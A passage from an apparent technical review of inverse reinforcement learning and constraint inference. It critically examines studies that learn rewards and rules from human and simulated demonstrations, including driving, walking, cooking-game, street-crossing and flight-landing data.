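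Little of this improvement comes from separating the two types of expert. Across 50 sets of demonstrations, fitting one reward to all the experts gave an error of 0.0267, and fitting two gave 0.0233, with standard deviations above 0.03 in both cases. The larger gain over the older methods probably comes from learning the reward instead of taking a wrong one as given, although the implementations also differ in other ways.

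MOCI still bans some permitted cells that neither expert visited, especially with few demonstrations. It also requires the number of types as an input. Its learned rewards give water a negative weight for both experts, even though water is also banned. This duplication is harmless on these grids, but if someone later drained the water and lifted the ban, the negative weight would still make the program avoid those cells unnecessarily.

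### Learning the reward under known constraints

Sometimes constraints are easier to write down than rewards. Traffic law states which lane to keep to, but a driver's preference for speed and dislike of changing lanes are harder to specify. In *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints*, Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020) infer only the reward and impose the constraints afterwards.

They assume that the demonstrator follows the logit model, so the frequencies of the demonstrated actions directly give the differences between their Q values. The method then solves a set of linear equations in each state, subtracting the value of what follows each action to find the immediate rewards. Like Bajgar and colleagues' later method, it avoids repeated planning.

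The planner then computes a second set of values for a driver who obeys the constraints:

Q_C(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ max Q_C(next state, a′) over permitted a′ ]

The maximum runs only over permitted actions, so an action's value cannot include rewards that the car could get only by breaking a rule. Because the constraint is not a penalty, a larger reward cannot outweigh it.

On the coloured grid from Levine and colleagues' work, the version of the new method that is given the dynamics had an expected value difference of 0.09 after 1.8 minutes of computation. The version that learns from samples scored 1.47 in 21 minutes, and standard maximum-entropy learning scored 11.58 in about eight hours. The data suited the new method very well, because there were 1.7 million recorded steps and their action frequencies matched its assumptions exactly.

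Kalweit and colleagues then studied lane changes in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. The demonstrators preferred to drive at a certain speed and avoid changing lanes, but they did not have to obey rules for safety or for keeping to the right. The researchers added those rules as constraints, and the program learned to drive competently from the equivalent of 30 minutes of demonstrations. It could keep right even though the demonstrators had not been following that rule. Because the researchers supplied the constraints, the experiment did not test whether the program could infer them.

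Unconstrained demonstrations also make the reward easier to recover, because they show how much the driver values the acts that the rule will later forbid. Most human drivers already obey some of the rules an engineer would want to add, so a reward learned from them may contain part of the rule as a penalty. A penalty on a forbidden act has no effect while a hard constraint rules that act out. But if the rule is a budget and the driver uses all of it, the demonstrations may not identify the reward, in which case the reward used with a different budget is a guess.

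## People demonstrating a rule known to the experimenters

Programs produced nearly all the demonstrations in the experiments so far. A program follows its rule exactly, apart from any mistakes its designers add, whereas people misjudge distances, react late and sometimes ignore a rule. In a few studies, people gave the demonstrations and the experimenters knew the rule, penalty or obstacle. These studies come closest to a direct test, because the experimenters can check what a method infers from human behaviour against the right answer.

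### People driving past simulated police

In 2011 Levine and colleagues also ran the police-car task with human demonstrations. The rule was again to go as fast as possible without speeding near police. The researchers gave the methods 2 to 16 demonstrations and scored each recovered reward on the training road and on new random roads.

The Gaussian-process method recovered a reward that reflected the rule more accurately than those from the linear maximum-entropy method and the 2010 feature-construction method. The researchers also drew an example map of each recovered reward, coloured by the reward for driving at top speed at each point on the road. The map of the true reward has a penalty around each police vehicle, and the Gaussian-process map was the closest to it. The maps are useful evidence because they show where the penalty lies, whereas a low expected value difference could come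 from a reward that slows the car near police for some other reason.

The Gaussian-process method did about as well with human demonstrations as with synthetic ones. Levine and colleagues inferred that its model of mistakes, the maximum-entropy model, reasonably describes how people fall short of the best driving. This inference is weak because expected value difference measures only how well a planner drives with the recovered reward. It does not test the model's specific predictions about mistakes, which are that a driver choosing between two actions takes the worse one 27 per cent of the time if its value is 1 unit lower, 12 per cent if it is 2 units lower, and 2 per cent if it is 4 units lower. If the human drivers made very few mistakes, almost any model of mistakes would have led to a good score.

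Mistakes of a different kind could also give a similar score. Suppose a driver always brakes one step late when a police car comes into range, and so speeds in 12 per cent of the steps near police. A maximum-entropy driver who loses 2 units of reward by speeding there speeds equally often, but at random moments. Levine and colleagues knew the true reward, so they could have run a better test by calculating how much reward each human mistake lost and checking whether the mistakes that lost the most were as rare as the model predicts.

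In the paper, Levine and colleagues also do not report how many people drove, how much those drivers practised beforehand or how often they broke the rule. Levine and colleagues mention "a human expert" on their project page and "the human expert" on their poster. If one person supplied all the demonstrations, the similar scores provide some evidence about that person's mistakes but little about people's mistakes in general.

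### An obstacle on the floor

Scobee and Sastry tested their search for hard constraints on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor to a fixed goal. The researchers divided the floor into cells one foot (30 cm) square and looked only for forbidden cells.

The researchers fitted a distance-based nominal reward to walks across the same space without the obstacle, rather than writing the reward by hand. They then looked for prohibitions that would explain how the walks changed once the obstacle was there. This reduces the risk of mistaking a preference, such as a demonstrator's dislike of a steep hill, for a prohibition. Some risk remains because a distance-based reward cannot represent every preference, such as one for gentle turns. The approach also requires demonstrations without the constraint. Such demonstrations are possible when an obstacle can be taken off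 the floor, but it is hard to record the same drivers on the same road without its speed limit.

The method found the central obstacle but missed some of its cells and banned three free cells. As with the forbidden hilltop corner in the nine-cell example, few predicted walks entered the missed cells once the method had banned the rest of the obstacle. Missing them does no harm on the same walk, but the shortest path for a robot starting from another side of the room might cross one.

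Chance could explain the three false bans. The method bans any cell that no recorded walk entered but that more than 9.5 per cent of predicted walks would enter. If each volunteer walked once and had a 10 per cent chance of entering a particular free cell, all 16 would miss it 19 per cent of the time. With many such cells on the floor, a few false bans are likely. Lowering the 9.5 per cent threshold to find the rest of the obstacle would probably add more false bans, as Scobee and Sastry acknowledge.

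### Three driving styles

A driving style can't be defined as exactly as the position of the walkers' obstacle. In *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, Levine and Koltun (2012) learned reward functions from sixteen 13-second human drives in a simulator with continuous steering, acceleration and braking. The drives showed an aggressive driver who cuts off other cars, an evasive driver who goes fast but keeps clear of them, and a tailgater.

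A continuous simulator has too many possible paths for the usual maximum-entropy calculation. Levine and Koltun therefore compared each drive only with slight variations of itself, using the approximation

log P ≈ ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log |−H| − (d/2) log 2π

Here g is the slope of the drive's total reward as the driver's actions change slightly, H is its curvature, and d is the number of action values in the drive. The first term is zero if the drive is at a peak of the reward and negative if it is on a slope. The second term is larger for rewards with a sharper peak. A driver who takes every corner perfectly on an unnecessarily long route still counts as a good demonstrator, because no slight change would improve the drive. However, the features must vary smoothly, so the method is poorly suited to a rule with an abrupt cutoff, such as the police rule's limit at two car-lengths.

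The reward was a nonlinear function of the car's speed, its position in the lane and its closeness to other cars on each side. Because the styles had no true reward, Levine and Koltun compared the learned driving with held-out human drives that started from the same positions. The last two columns give the time spent within two car-lengths of another car.

| Style | Driver | Average speed | Time close behind | Time close in front |
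|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Learned | 158.1 km/h | 3.5 s | 12.5 s |
| Aggressive | Human | 158.2 km/h | 3.5 s | 16.7 s |
| Evasive | Learned | 150.1 km/h | 7.2 s | 3.7 s |
| Evasive | Human | 149.5 km/h | 4.5 s | 2.8 s |
| Tailgater | Learned | 97.5 km/h | 111.0 s | 0.0 s |
| Tailgater | Human | 115.3 km/h | 99.5 s | 7.0 s |

Levine and Koltun conclude that the learned statistics closely resemble the human ones. This is true of the aggressive driver's speed and of the broad differences between styles. But the learned tailgater drove 15 per cent slower than the human demonstrator and never got in front of another car, and the learned evasive driver spent 60 per cent longer close behind other cars than the human did.

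These statistics also measure nearly the same things as the training features and do not show how the features combine. For example, they would not reveal whether the evasive driver slowed down near another car. The reward maps provide a separate check, because each style's name implies where its reward should be high. The aggressive reward was high in front of other cars, the tailgater's was high behind them, and the evasive reward was low around them. The maps confirm the direction of each preference but not its size.

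### Helping another player in a cooking game

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a preference that nobody had told the participants to show. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a version of the cooking game Overcooked. The player earned 10 points for each onion soup delivered within a 60-second round. A second cook, controlled by a program, had to walk farther to fetch onions and called for help when passing empty-handed. The player could help by putting an onion on a bridge between the two kitchens, but this left less time for making soup.

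In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup and White participants 0.14, a statistically significant difference. Ethnicity may not be the only cause. Oliveira and colleagues report that gender also influenced behaviour, and 78 per cent of the White participants were women, compared with 52 per cent of the Latino participants.

They extracted 2,958 short sequences from that round, each running from picking up an onion to putting it down. In 476 of them, the player gave the onion away. They trained a separate neural reward for each group with Wulfmeier and colleagues' maximum-entropy method. Onions in the player's own pot had a high value in both groups' rewards. On a scale where that value is 1, the value of the other cook having an onion was 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group.

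The experimenters knew how the game awarded points and what helping cost, but not how much each participant valued helping. The recovered values have the same order as the sharing rates, which is only partly reassuring because both come from the same rounds. The 18 numbers that describe each situation leave out the call for help, so the reward cannot directly represent a rule such as "help when someone asks", the kind of context-dependent preference that a weighted sum would miss.

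A player's history also affected how much they shared. In the second round, participants took the harder side of the kitchen, and a program-controlled partner helped a random half of them. Those who had received help shared significantly more in the third round than in the first, while the others hardly changed. A reward learned from the first round has no feature for having received help, so it would predict the same behaviour for both groups.

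Oliveira and colleagues ran two transfer tests. In all six new kitchen layouts, the reward learned from Latino participants gave sharing a higher value, relative to cooking, than the reward learned from White participants did. The second test used a different task, in which a program with a regular income decides at each step whether to give one unit of money to a poorer agent. They matched the features by hand, so that "the other cook has an onion" became "the other agent has the resource", and added a penalty for running out of money. The program using the Latino group's reward donated more often than the one using the White group's.

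The donation test was run only on programs, not on people. The two groups' programs differed only in the value they placed on the other agent having money, which was 0.27 for one and 0.08 for the other. The program with the higher value donated more, which shows that the planner uses this value but not that people who share onions also give away money. Oliveira and colleagues suggest testing people on the donation task. They also note that they paid participants the same whatever their score, so helping cost no money, and that the difference between the groups might change if it did.

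### Penalties stated in points

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, November 2026) analysed 5,803 rounds of a street-crossing game played by 52 people. Players had 30 seconds to cross several roads. They earned 5 points for each step forward and 50 for each second left at the end. A collision ended the round and deducted 100, 500 or 1,000 points, depending on the colour of the car. The experimenters knew these penalties exactly, unlike the value of helping in the cooking game. Part of the players' pay depended on their score. Before playing, they took a ten-question quiz on the rules and went over any wrong answers with the experimenter.

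Under these rules, the penalty for a collision depends on context, and anyone can calculate it. Suppose a player expects to finish with 10 seconds left and earn a 500-point bonus. Leaving aside the small reward for steps forward, hitting the car with the lowest penalty loses 600 points in total, and hitting the car with the highest loses 1,500. Waiting one second loses 50. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the risk of a collision by at least about 8 percentage points in front of the lowest-penalty car, or about 3 in front of the highest-penalty car.

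The study did not test whether inverse reinforcement learning could recover these penalties. The researchers gave the learner a collision penalty proportional to the true one, along with rewards for finishing early, and it inferred only the rest of the reward. This reward had a correlation of about 0.75 with one learned by a standard adversarial method. The two rewards could both still be wrong, because the researchers did not compare either with the points in the instructions.

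The researchers' own method, which lets the planning horizon vary with the situation, predicted 64.7 per cent of people's actions in held-out rounds. The standard method predicted 54.9 per cent, and behaviour cloning, which infers no reward, predicted 68.9 per cent. In all ten kinds of situation the researchers examined, the learned reward favoured moving forward over waiting, although people waited more often in six of them. Any caution in the program's behaviour must therefore come from planning ahead, which includes accounting for the collision penalty the researchers supplied.

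The same data are public and would allow a direct test. The recorded state includes the penalty level of the cars on the next road, so someone could withhold the collision penalty from the learner and check whether it infers a larger penalty for cars with a higher level.

### Demonstrators who know that they are teaching

People may behave differently when they know someone will learn from them. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) uses data that Ho and colleagues collected from 60 people navigating coloured grids. Participants earned 10 points for reaching the goal. Each of three tile colours was either safe or lost them 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Each point was worth two cents. Some participants played only for their own points. The others knew a learner would watch their demonstration and then play on a different grid, and that the learner's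 points would also count towards their bonus. The teachers were more likely to visit several safe colours and to walk in loops over safe tiles.

Suppose a robot has to infer a constraint, whether walking on grass is banned, by watching a person who can reach a goal over grass or pavement. If grass is allowed, someone just going to the goal takes either route equally often, but someone teaching always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot starts with a probability of one-half that grass is banned, and the person takes the pavement. If the robot assumes the person is just going to the goal, the probability of a ban rises to two-thirds. If it assumes the person is teaching, the probability rises to one, and the robot may have inferred a false ban if the person was not teaching.

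Milli and Dragan measured how often a program picked the correct reward out of the eight. The program did best when people were teaching and it assumed they were not. It did worst when it wrongly assumed that people were teaching. Only 70 per cent of the participants who had been asked to teach fitted the teaching model better than the ordinary one. Researchers who ask people to demonstrate a rule may therefore get clearer evidence than everyday behaviour would provide, and may report higher accuracy than a program would reach by watching people who are not trying to teach it.

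Experimenters who know the reward for each colour can also measure loss exactly. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports a user study with seven people and 35 trials, using a regret score that is 0 if the recovered reward leads to the best policy and 1 if it does no better than random behaviour.

The main designs differ in how much the experimenters knew and in whether they used that knowledge to check the result:

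| Study | Task or instruction | Known to the experimenters | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues, police cars | Drive fast, but not near police | The full reward | Loss of true reward on old and new roads |
| Scobee and Sastry, obstacle | Walk to a goal | The obstacle's position | Which cells the method banned |
| Levine and Koltun, driving styles | Drive in one of three styles | The name of the style | Similarity to held-out drives |
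| Oliveira and colleagues, cooking | Deliver as many soups as possible | The scoring, but not the value of helping | Differences between groups, and programs' choices in new tasks |
| Kim, Jeong and colleagues, street crossing | Cross quickly and avoid penalties that depend on car colour | The full scoring | Prediction of actions, and agreement between two learned rewards |
| Milli and Dragan, coloured tiles | Earn points, or also teach a learner | The full reward | How often the program picked the correct reward |

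### Obeying an instruction and respecting a rule

People do not always follow a rule just because an experimenter states it. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, ran online experiments with 14,034 people. In the baseline experiments, 55 to 70 per cent followed an arbitrary rule that was costly to obey. If each of 16 volunteers had a 70 per cent chance of obeying such a rule, the chance that all of them would obey it is only 0.3 per cent. Scobee and Sastry's method, which drops a ban after a single violation, would then almost always miss the rule. A physical obstacle avoids this problem because people have an obvious reason to walk around it.

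Gächter and colleagues explain obedience by four factors: intrinsic respect for rules, incentives such as fines, beliefs about what others do and expect, and concern for other people. A recovered penalty combines all four into one number. Suppose one driver slows down near police to avoid a fine, and another because the experimenter asked them to. Their demonstrations could be identical, but the first driver would probably speed past a police car that could not issue fines, and the second might ignore police after leaving the laboratory. Commenting on the study in the University of Amsterdam's *Why we follow rules even when no one's watching* (2025), Molleman attributes obedience partly to a sincere belief that rules are legitimate, but an instructed demonstrator may follow the experimenter's rule without believing this.

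The stakes in a game are also much lower than on a road. In the street-crossing game, a car hit the player in about 42 per cent of rounds. Kim, Jeong and colleagues also analysed an earlier highway game, in which 47 people earned points for speed and lost 200 for a collision. A player at top speed earned 200 points in less than a second and a half, and 72 per cent of drives ended in a collision. These players may have been sensibly trading risk for points, but we can infer little from their choices about how much they would give up to avoid a real crash.

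An instructed rule is also easier to recover because the experimenters know what it depends on. Levine and colleagues knew that their rule involved speed and distance to police, so they could include both as features. A driver's own rule may depend on something nobody recorded, such as a child beside the road or a passenger who feels sick.

Drivers instructed not to speed near police are not told how much reward to give up to obey. Levine and colleagues chose the size of the penalty when they wrote the true reward, so human driving could confirm where the penalty applies but not how large it is for the driver. An experimenter could measure its size by offering people increasing payments to break the rule and recording the amount they accept. Someone might disregard an arbitrary instruction for a few cents but refuse any payment to break a rule of their own.

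## Recorded human driving with unknown constraints

Nobody knows exactly which limits drivers on public roads observe, so researchers who infer a constraint from recorded traffic have no true constraint to compare it with. They can check whether it fits driving held out from training, agrees with a written rule, and seems plausible to people. Liu and colleagues' benchmark avoided this problem by placing trained agents with imposed limits among the recorded cars, but its results describe those agents rather than the recorded drivers.

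All of these checks can mislead. A program with the wrong constraint can still reproduce ordinary driving, and a plausible constraint may not be the one drivers follow. Drivers also break many written rules, so those rules are a less reliable standard than they seem.

### How often drivers keep the written rules

In 2024, 44 per cent of cars on British motorways exceeded the speed limit in free-flowing traffic, according to the Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain*. The figure was 43 per cent on 30 mph roads and 9 per cent on single carriageways with the national limit. Compliance has improved since 2018, when 50 per cent of cars exceeded the limit on motorways and 51 per cent on 30 mph roads, according to Road Safety GB's *Speed limit compliance increases in 2024* (2025). Even so, a program that inferred a strict 70 mph limit from motorway traffic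 would match the law but not the behaviour of many drivers.

The limit for cars on single carriageways is 60 mph, and many people may not want to go faster than that on a two-way road anyway. The low figure for these roads therefore does not show that drivers respect that limit more.

Compliance also depends on context. Business Motoring's *Speeding down since 2018, finds DfT* reports that 70 per cent of cars exceed the limit on 30 mph roads at 5 am. The limit these drivers actually follow may depend on traffic, the chance of meeting a pedestrian or the chance of a fine, and the counts cannot separate these factors. The Department for Transport picks sites away from junctions, hills, sharp bends and speed cameras to measure the speeds drivers choose freely. Its figures are therefore like data from the police-car task that cover the open road but leave out the stretch near the police.

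A roadside counter records cars without identifying their drivers, so a speeding rate of 44 per cent could mean that 44 per cent of drivers always speed, or that every driver speeds on 44 per cent of trips. Surveys suggest that speeding is widespread among drivers. In one by the road-safety charity IAM RoadSmart, 61 per cent of British respondents admitted to breaking a 30 mph limit in the past 12 months. In the Colorado Department of Transportation's *Most Coloradans speed on highways, new CDOT report says* (2026), 73 per cent of Coloradans say they speed on main highways at least some of the time.

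Drivers almost never break some rules, such as the rule against driving the wrong way on a motorway. But *More than two wrong-way driving incidents recorded daily on English motorways* (Musa, 2026) reports 922 such incidents in 2025. A week of recordings from the whole English network would contain about 18 of them. Some of these drivers may have taken the wrong slip road by mistake, but a program cannot distinguish mistakes from deliberate violations using only the drivers' paths.

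### How one speeding driver removes a limit

These exceptions are a serious problem for Scobee and Sastry's method, which never bans anything that a demonstrator did. Suppose 100 cars drive on a road with a limit of 70 mph. Each driver either keeps to the limit or exceeds it, and exceeding it saves time worth 1 unit of reward. Without a limit, the maximum-entropy model predicts that 73 cars would go faster than 70 mph. The table gives the log-likelihood of the recordings under three explanations.

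| Explanation | Nobody speeds | One driver speeds |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | −131.3 | −130.3 |
| Ban on speeding | 0 | −∞ |
| Penalty of 5.6 for speeding | −1.0 | −5.6 |

A ban on driving above 70 fits recordings of 100 drivers perfectly if none of them speeds. If even one does, the recordings are impossible under the ban, so the method has to infer that there is no limit and treat it as a coincidence that the other 99 drivers stayed below 70.

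If the method could set the limit at any speed, it would set it at the speed of the fastest recorded car. One driver at 93 mph would move the inferred limit to 93, and further recordings could only raise it, so more data would make the estimate worse. At the British rate of speeding, ten motorway cars picked at random would all be within the limit only 0.3 per cent of the time, so the estimate would be too high almost at once. A researcher could delete the speeding trips first, but that requires knowing the limit the method is supposed to find.

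A penalty can account for the exception, and the best-fitting penalty shrinks as speeding becomes more common. If 44 of the 100 drivers speed, it falls from 5.6 to about 1.2, only slightly more than the value of the time saved. A penalty that small describes the average driver's mild reluctance to speed, but it no longer resembles a rule against speeding.

### A limit on the average trip

A soft constraint also tolerates exceptions, because it limits only the average cost over all trips. Gaurav and colleagues infer one from recorded traffic in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*.

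Their method takes the reward as given and learns the cost function c. It alternates between two steps:

1. Find the policy that earns the most reward while keeping its average total cost within the budget β, and add it to a collection.
2. Adjust the cost function to make the collected policies expensive while keeping the human demonstrations within the budget.

The second step minimises

−J_mix(c) + λ max(0, J_E(c) − β)

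where J_mix is the average cost of the collected policies and J_E that of the demonstrations. If β is 0.1 and the demonstrations cost 0.05 on average, the second term is zero and costs are free to rise. If the demonstrations cost 0.2, then with the researchers' λ of 15 the second term is 1.5, and the method lowers the cost of places where people drive. One speeding driver among a hundred barely changes J_E, so the method can keep a high cost on speeding.

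Gaurav and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their method, which considers every collected policy separately, ends with a policy that behaves exactly like the expert. The proof assumes that no other policy earns the same reward as the expert. It does not cover the practical version, which uses a weighted mixture of the collected policies and gives more weight to those least like the demonstrations.

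The researcher has to choose the budget, and the choice can affect which costs the method learns. In theory, doubling both the costs and the budget changes nothing, but the network in the experiments outputs costs between 0 and 1, so it cannot always scale them to match the budget. On two test grids, a larger budget led the method to mark more cells as costly. For the highway data, the budget was 0.1 and the discount factor 0.99. At the start of a trip, this allows a tenth of one fully forbidden step. After 460 steps, discounting has shrunk the cost of each such step to about a hundredth, so the same budget allows about ten of them.

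The highway test used about 100 trajectories from HighD, the German motorway recordings in Liu and colleagues' benchmark. The cost depended only on the car's speed and its distance to the car ahead. For all three methods tested, the estimated required distance grew with speed. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), all three estimates were roughly 60 to 80 metres, or 3 to 4 seconds of driving. Near 40 m/s, the new method's estimate was 125 to 150 metres, while Anwar and colleagues' method and an adversarial method gave 160 to 180 metres.

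These distances are measured between the centres of the two cars, so the gap between bumpers is a car's length shorter. Even after that correction, the boundary is well above the commonly advised two seconds. German drivers probably do not regard three seconds as the minimum allowed gap. The method raises the cost of states that its own policies visit more often than people do, and people may rarely have driven at short distances because the road was not busy. Agreement among the three methods adds little evidence, because they all learned from the same trips and used the same assumed reward.

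Gaurav and colleagues checked the fit and plausibility of the highway results by plotting the recorded speeds and distances over the learned costs. Fewer of the recorded situations fell in the high-cost region under their method than under the other two, and only their method did not assign a high cost to very large gaps, which are obviously safe.

Their robot experiments show why a good match to behaviour would not have settled the question either. On HalfCheetah, where they knew the true constraint, Anwar and colleagues' method matched the expert's positions better, with a distance of 7.5 against 10.2, but inferred the constraint much less accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.35 against 0.05. On a real road, researchers could have measured only the match to behaviour, which in this experiment favoured the method with the less accurate constraint.

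A second test on recorded traffic used about 1,000 lane changes from ExiD, another German highway dataset. The cost depended on the car's sideways speed and its distance from the centre of the lane it was moving to. Far from that lane, the learned constraint allowed only movement towards it, and within about 2.5 metres it allowed movement in either direction. The other two methods found no sensible constraint. The result is plausible, but the researchers had selected trips in which the driver completed a lane change with no other vehicles nearby. Completing a lane change requires moving towards the new lane, so the constraint mostly describes the drivers' goal.

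### Learned constraints in a motion planner

A constraint can be useful to an engineer even if no driver would recognise it. A self-driving car needs a motion planner, a program that picks the car's path for the next few seconds. Rezaee and Yadmellat (2021) argue in *How To Not Drive* that engineers can easily write down what makes a path smooth and comfortable but struggle to write constraints that suit every context. For example, a fixed gap for passing parked cars works on most streets but may leave no permitted path on a narrow one.

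They learned constraints from the US-101 highway portion of NGSIM, a set of overhead recordings of American traffic. At each moment, their planner generates 91 candidate paths by combining 7 sideways positions with 13 speeds. It discards the paths that the current constraint forbids, then picks the best remaining one using a hand-written cost function that favours driving smoothly, staying in the car's own lane and keeping close to the speed limit.

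The method then has to identify which of the planner's choices are mistakes. A separate neural network, trained only on human driving, compresses an image of the traffic and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar situations well and unfamiliar ones badly. For instance, when the researchers placed the car too close to another vehicle, the reconstruction omitted that vehicle. If the planner's path leads to a situation that the network reconstructs badly, the method labels it as forbidden. It labels everything the human drivers did as allowed, trains a classifier on both kinds of example, and repeats the process.

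This resembles Scobee and Sastry's reasoning about attractive paths that nobody took, but it uses a classifier instead of a strict list of bans. One reckless driver adds a few "allowed" labels to many "forbidden" ones, which should change the classifier only slightly. The classifier also takes the surrounding traffic as input, so the area it allows changes from moment to moment.

With the learned constraint, the planner's path led to a collision in 0.5 per cent of cases and left the road in 0.3 per cent. In another 1.6 per cent, the constraint ruled out all 91 candidates, so the planner found no path. Rezaee and Yadmellat acknowledge that the constraints were rather restrictive. They do not give the collision rate of the same planner without the learned constraint, so it is unclear how much the constraint contributed to safety.

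A collision rate below 1 per cent is also less reassuring than it sounds, because each plan covers only about five seconds. An hour of driving contains 720 such stretches, so a rate of 0.5 per cent would mean three or four collisions an hour. This calculation can't predict collisions on the road, where a real planner would revise its path constantly and other drivers would react. The test evaluated one plan at a time, and the other cars followed their recorded paths whatever the planner did.

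The study tested whether a planner could drive safely for a few seconds. It could not have shown whether drivers respect the speed limit, because the planner's target speed was the limit itself, so the planner was unlikely to exceed it.

### DRIVE and its zero violations

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIVE*, wanted rules that vary with context and allow for degrees of acceptability. Their system learns how natural each small movement is for a human driver. If s is the current state and s′ the next one, the model is

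p(s′ | s) ∝ exp( −φ(s, s′) )

where φ is a learned cost that is never negative. Movements that people often make should have a cost near zero. The planner may then use only movements with a cost of at most 0.05. Because the states include the positions of nearby vehicles, the same acceleration can be acceptable on a clear road and unacceptable behind another car. The researchers also set hard limits by hand: a top speed of 13.9 m/s (50 km/h), a maximum acceleration of 5 m/s² and a distance of at least 10 metres to the vehicle in front.

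They trained the system on 80 per cent of the 384 trajectories in one recording from inD, a set of drone recordings of urban junctions. They then tested it on three other recordings: another from inD, one of a roundabout from the related dataset rounD, and one from HighD. The table gives the violation rates for DRIVE's own planner.

| Recording | Learned constraint | 10-metre distance | Speed limit or vehicle dynamics |
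|---|---|---|---|
| inD, used for training | 0.00% | 1.18% | 3.92% |
| inD, new recording | 0.08% | 3.31% | 5.84% |
| rounD, roundabout | 0.00% | 4.70% | 3.34% |
| HighD, motorway | 0.00% | 4.58% | 3.62% |

The near-zero figures in the first column count violations of the constraint that DRIVE learned, which its planner is built to obey. Geng and colleagues present these figures as evidence that DRIVE follows human preferences and transfers to new roads, but a constraint that permitted everything would also give a violation rate of 0.00 per cent on every road.

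The printed training formula makes this a practical concern. It minimizes the total cost of the human movements and treats the remaining term of the likelihood as a constant, although that term depends on φ. Without that term, the best solution assigns zero cost to every movement, including reckless ones. The published maps show forbidden areas, so the trained network evidently did not reach this solution, but a zero violation rate cannot show how close it came.

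DRIVE also had no clear advantage over the other planners. On the new inD recording, a simple search method never violated the learned constraint, and a standard method for constrained reinforcement learning had a higher success rate than DRIVE (90 per cent against 85 per cent).

The hand-written limits are also a poor standard for judging the learned constraint. Cars queuing at a junction are much less than 10 metres apart, so breaking the distance rule there may be normal driving. On the motorway, the listed top speed of 50 km/h is less than half the average speed of the recorded traffic. A direct test of the learned constraint would count how many movements by new human drivers it forbids and how many deliberately reckless movements it allows.

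### Predicting drivers at a roundabout

It is easier to test whether a recovered reward predicts what drivers do next. Wu, Sun and colleagues did this in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2020), using recordings of American roundabouts from the INTERACTION dataset. They used 113 drives without nearby traffic and 233 pairs of drives in which one car merged in front of or behind another, and kept 33 of the drives and 83 of the pairs for testing.

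Levine and Koltun's approximation to the maximum-entropy model misses alternatives such as going first instead of giving way, because it considers only slight variations of the recorded path. Wu and colleagues instead generate a varied sample of realistic paths τ₁, …, τ_K and let it stand in for all possible paths:

P(ξ) ≈ exp R(ξ) / Σₘ exp R(τₘ)

The sample has to be balanced. Suppose giving way and going first have the same reward, but 90 of 100 sampled paths give way. The formula then gives going first a probability of only 10 per cent, instead of the 50 per cent that the model implies. The researchers correct for this by grouping paths with similar features and resampling so that the groups are about equally large.

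They compared each predicted path with the real one, first at the original roundabouts and then at merging points with a different layout. The table gives the average error in metres.

| Method | Free driving | Free driving, new place | Merging | Merging, new place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.066 | 0.072 |
| Levine and Koltun's approximation | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
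| Single best path | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Neural reward and policy | 3.73 | 46.70 | 1.53 | 4.69 |

The sampling method was the most accurate in every column and trained in about six minutes, while the two methods closest to it took an hour or more. The neural method had to learn its own features from 80 drives or 150 pairs, which Wu and colleagues consider too few. The errors in new places are more useful because they show that the reward did not depend heavily on the shape of one roundabout.

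A reward can predict driving accurately without containing the drivers' constraints. The reward here is a weighted sum of features, and the speed feature is the squared difference between the car's speed and the speed limit. On a 30 mph road, driving at 25 mph therefore loses as much reward as driving at 35 mph. Whatever its weight, this feature makes the speed limit a target speed rather than an upper bound.

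The weights on distance to the other car are also easy to misread, because they describe only how people choose among collision-free paths. The program had already removed every path with a collision from the sample. In the merging data the weights are 0.007 and 0.022, on a scale where the weight on speeding up and braking is 1, but these small values don't show that drivers hardly care how close they come to a collision. The researchers imposed the ban on collisions, and a planner that used the learned reward without it might accept a crash for a smoother ride.

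### Prediction, safety and the constraint itself

Suppose drivers on a 70 mph motorway treat 80 as their limit because they expect no fine below it. A program that copied the recorded mix of speeds would predict the drivers well but break the law as often as they do, while one that never exceeded 60 would stay within the law but predict them badly. Only a program that recovered the 80 mph limit and the reason for it could predict what would happen if the police started fining people at 75.

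The four studies of recorded traffic did different parts of this:

| Study | Predicting drivers | Driving safely | Naming the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaurav and colleagues | Plots of recorded driving over the learned costs | Not measured on recorded roads | Judged by plausibility |
| Rezaee and Yadmellat | Not measured | Collisions and leaving the road, one plan at a time | Not tested |
| Geng and colleagues | Differences from recorded paths | Violations of hand-written limits and of the learned constraint | Judged from maps of forbidden areas |
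| Wu and colleagues | Error on new drives, including at new places | Not measured, because the sampler excluded collisions | Not tested |

None of them could test the last column properly, because that takes more than recordings of ordinary traffic. If researchers recorded the same road before and after the authorities lowered its speed limit, they could check whether the inferred limit fell too. Recordings from before and after the authorities installed a speed camera would help show whether drivers were responding to the rule or to the chance of a fine. Both tests would need a similar road without the change for comparison, because other things can change on a road at the same time.

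### Deviations in flight data

Airline pilots follow detailed written procedures, so the rules behind flight recordings are better known than those behind recorded driving. In *Quantifying Pilot Operational Deviations Based on Flight Data via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Gao and Zhang (2026) studied 3,325 landing approaches on the route from Lhasa to Chengdu. They divided vertical speed, turning and acceleration into three categories each, giving 27 possible states. The flights spent about 90 per cent of the time in the normal state, in which the aircraft descends at 400 to 1,000 feet per minute and holds its heading and speed.

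The researchers used the 20% of training flights that spent the most time in the normal state as demonstrations. They fitted a maximum-entropy reward with ten features, such as "holding heading" and "descending too fast", and used it to score whole flights. The score combines the value of the states a flight passed through with how far each change of state fell short of the best available change.

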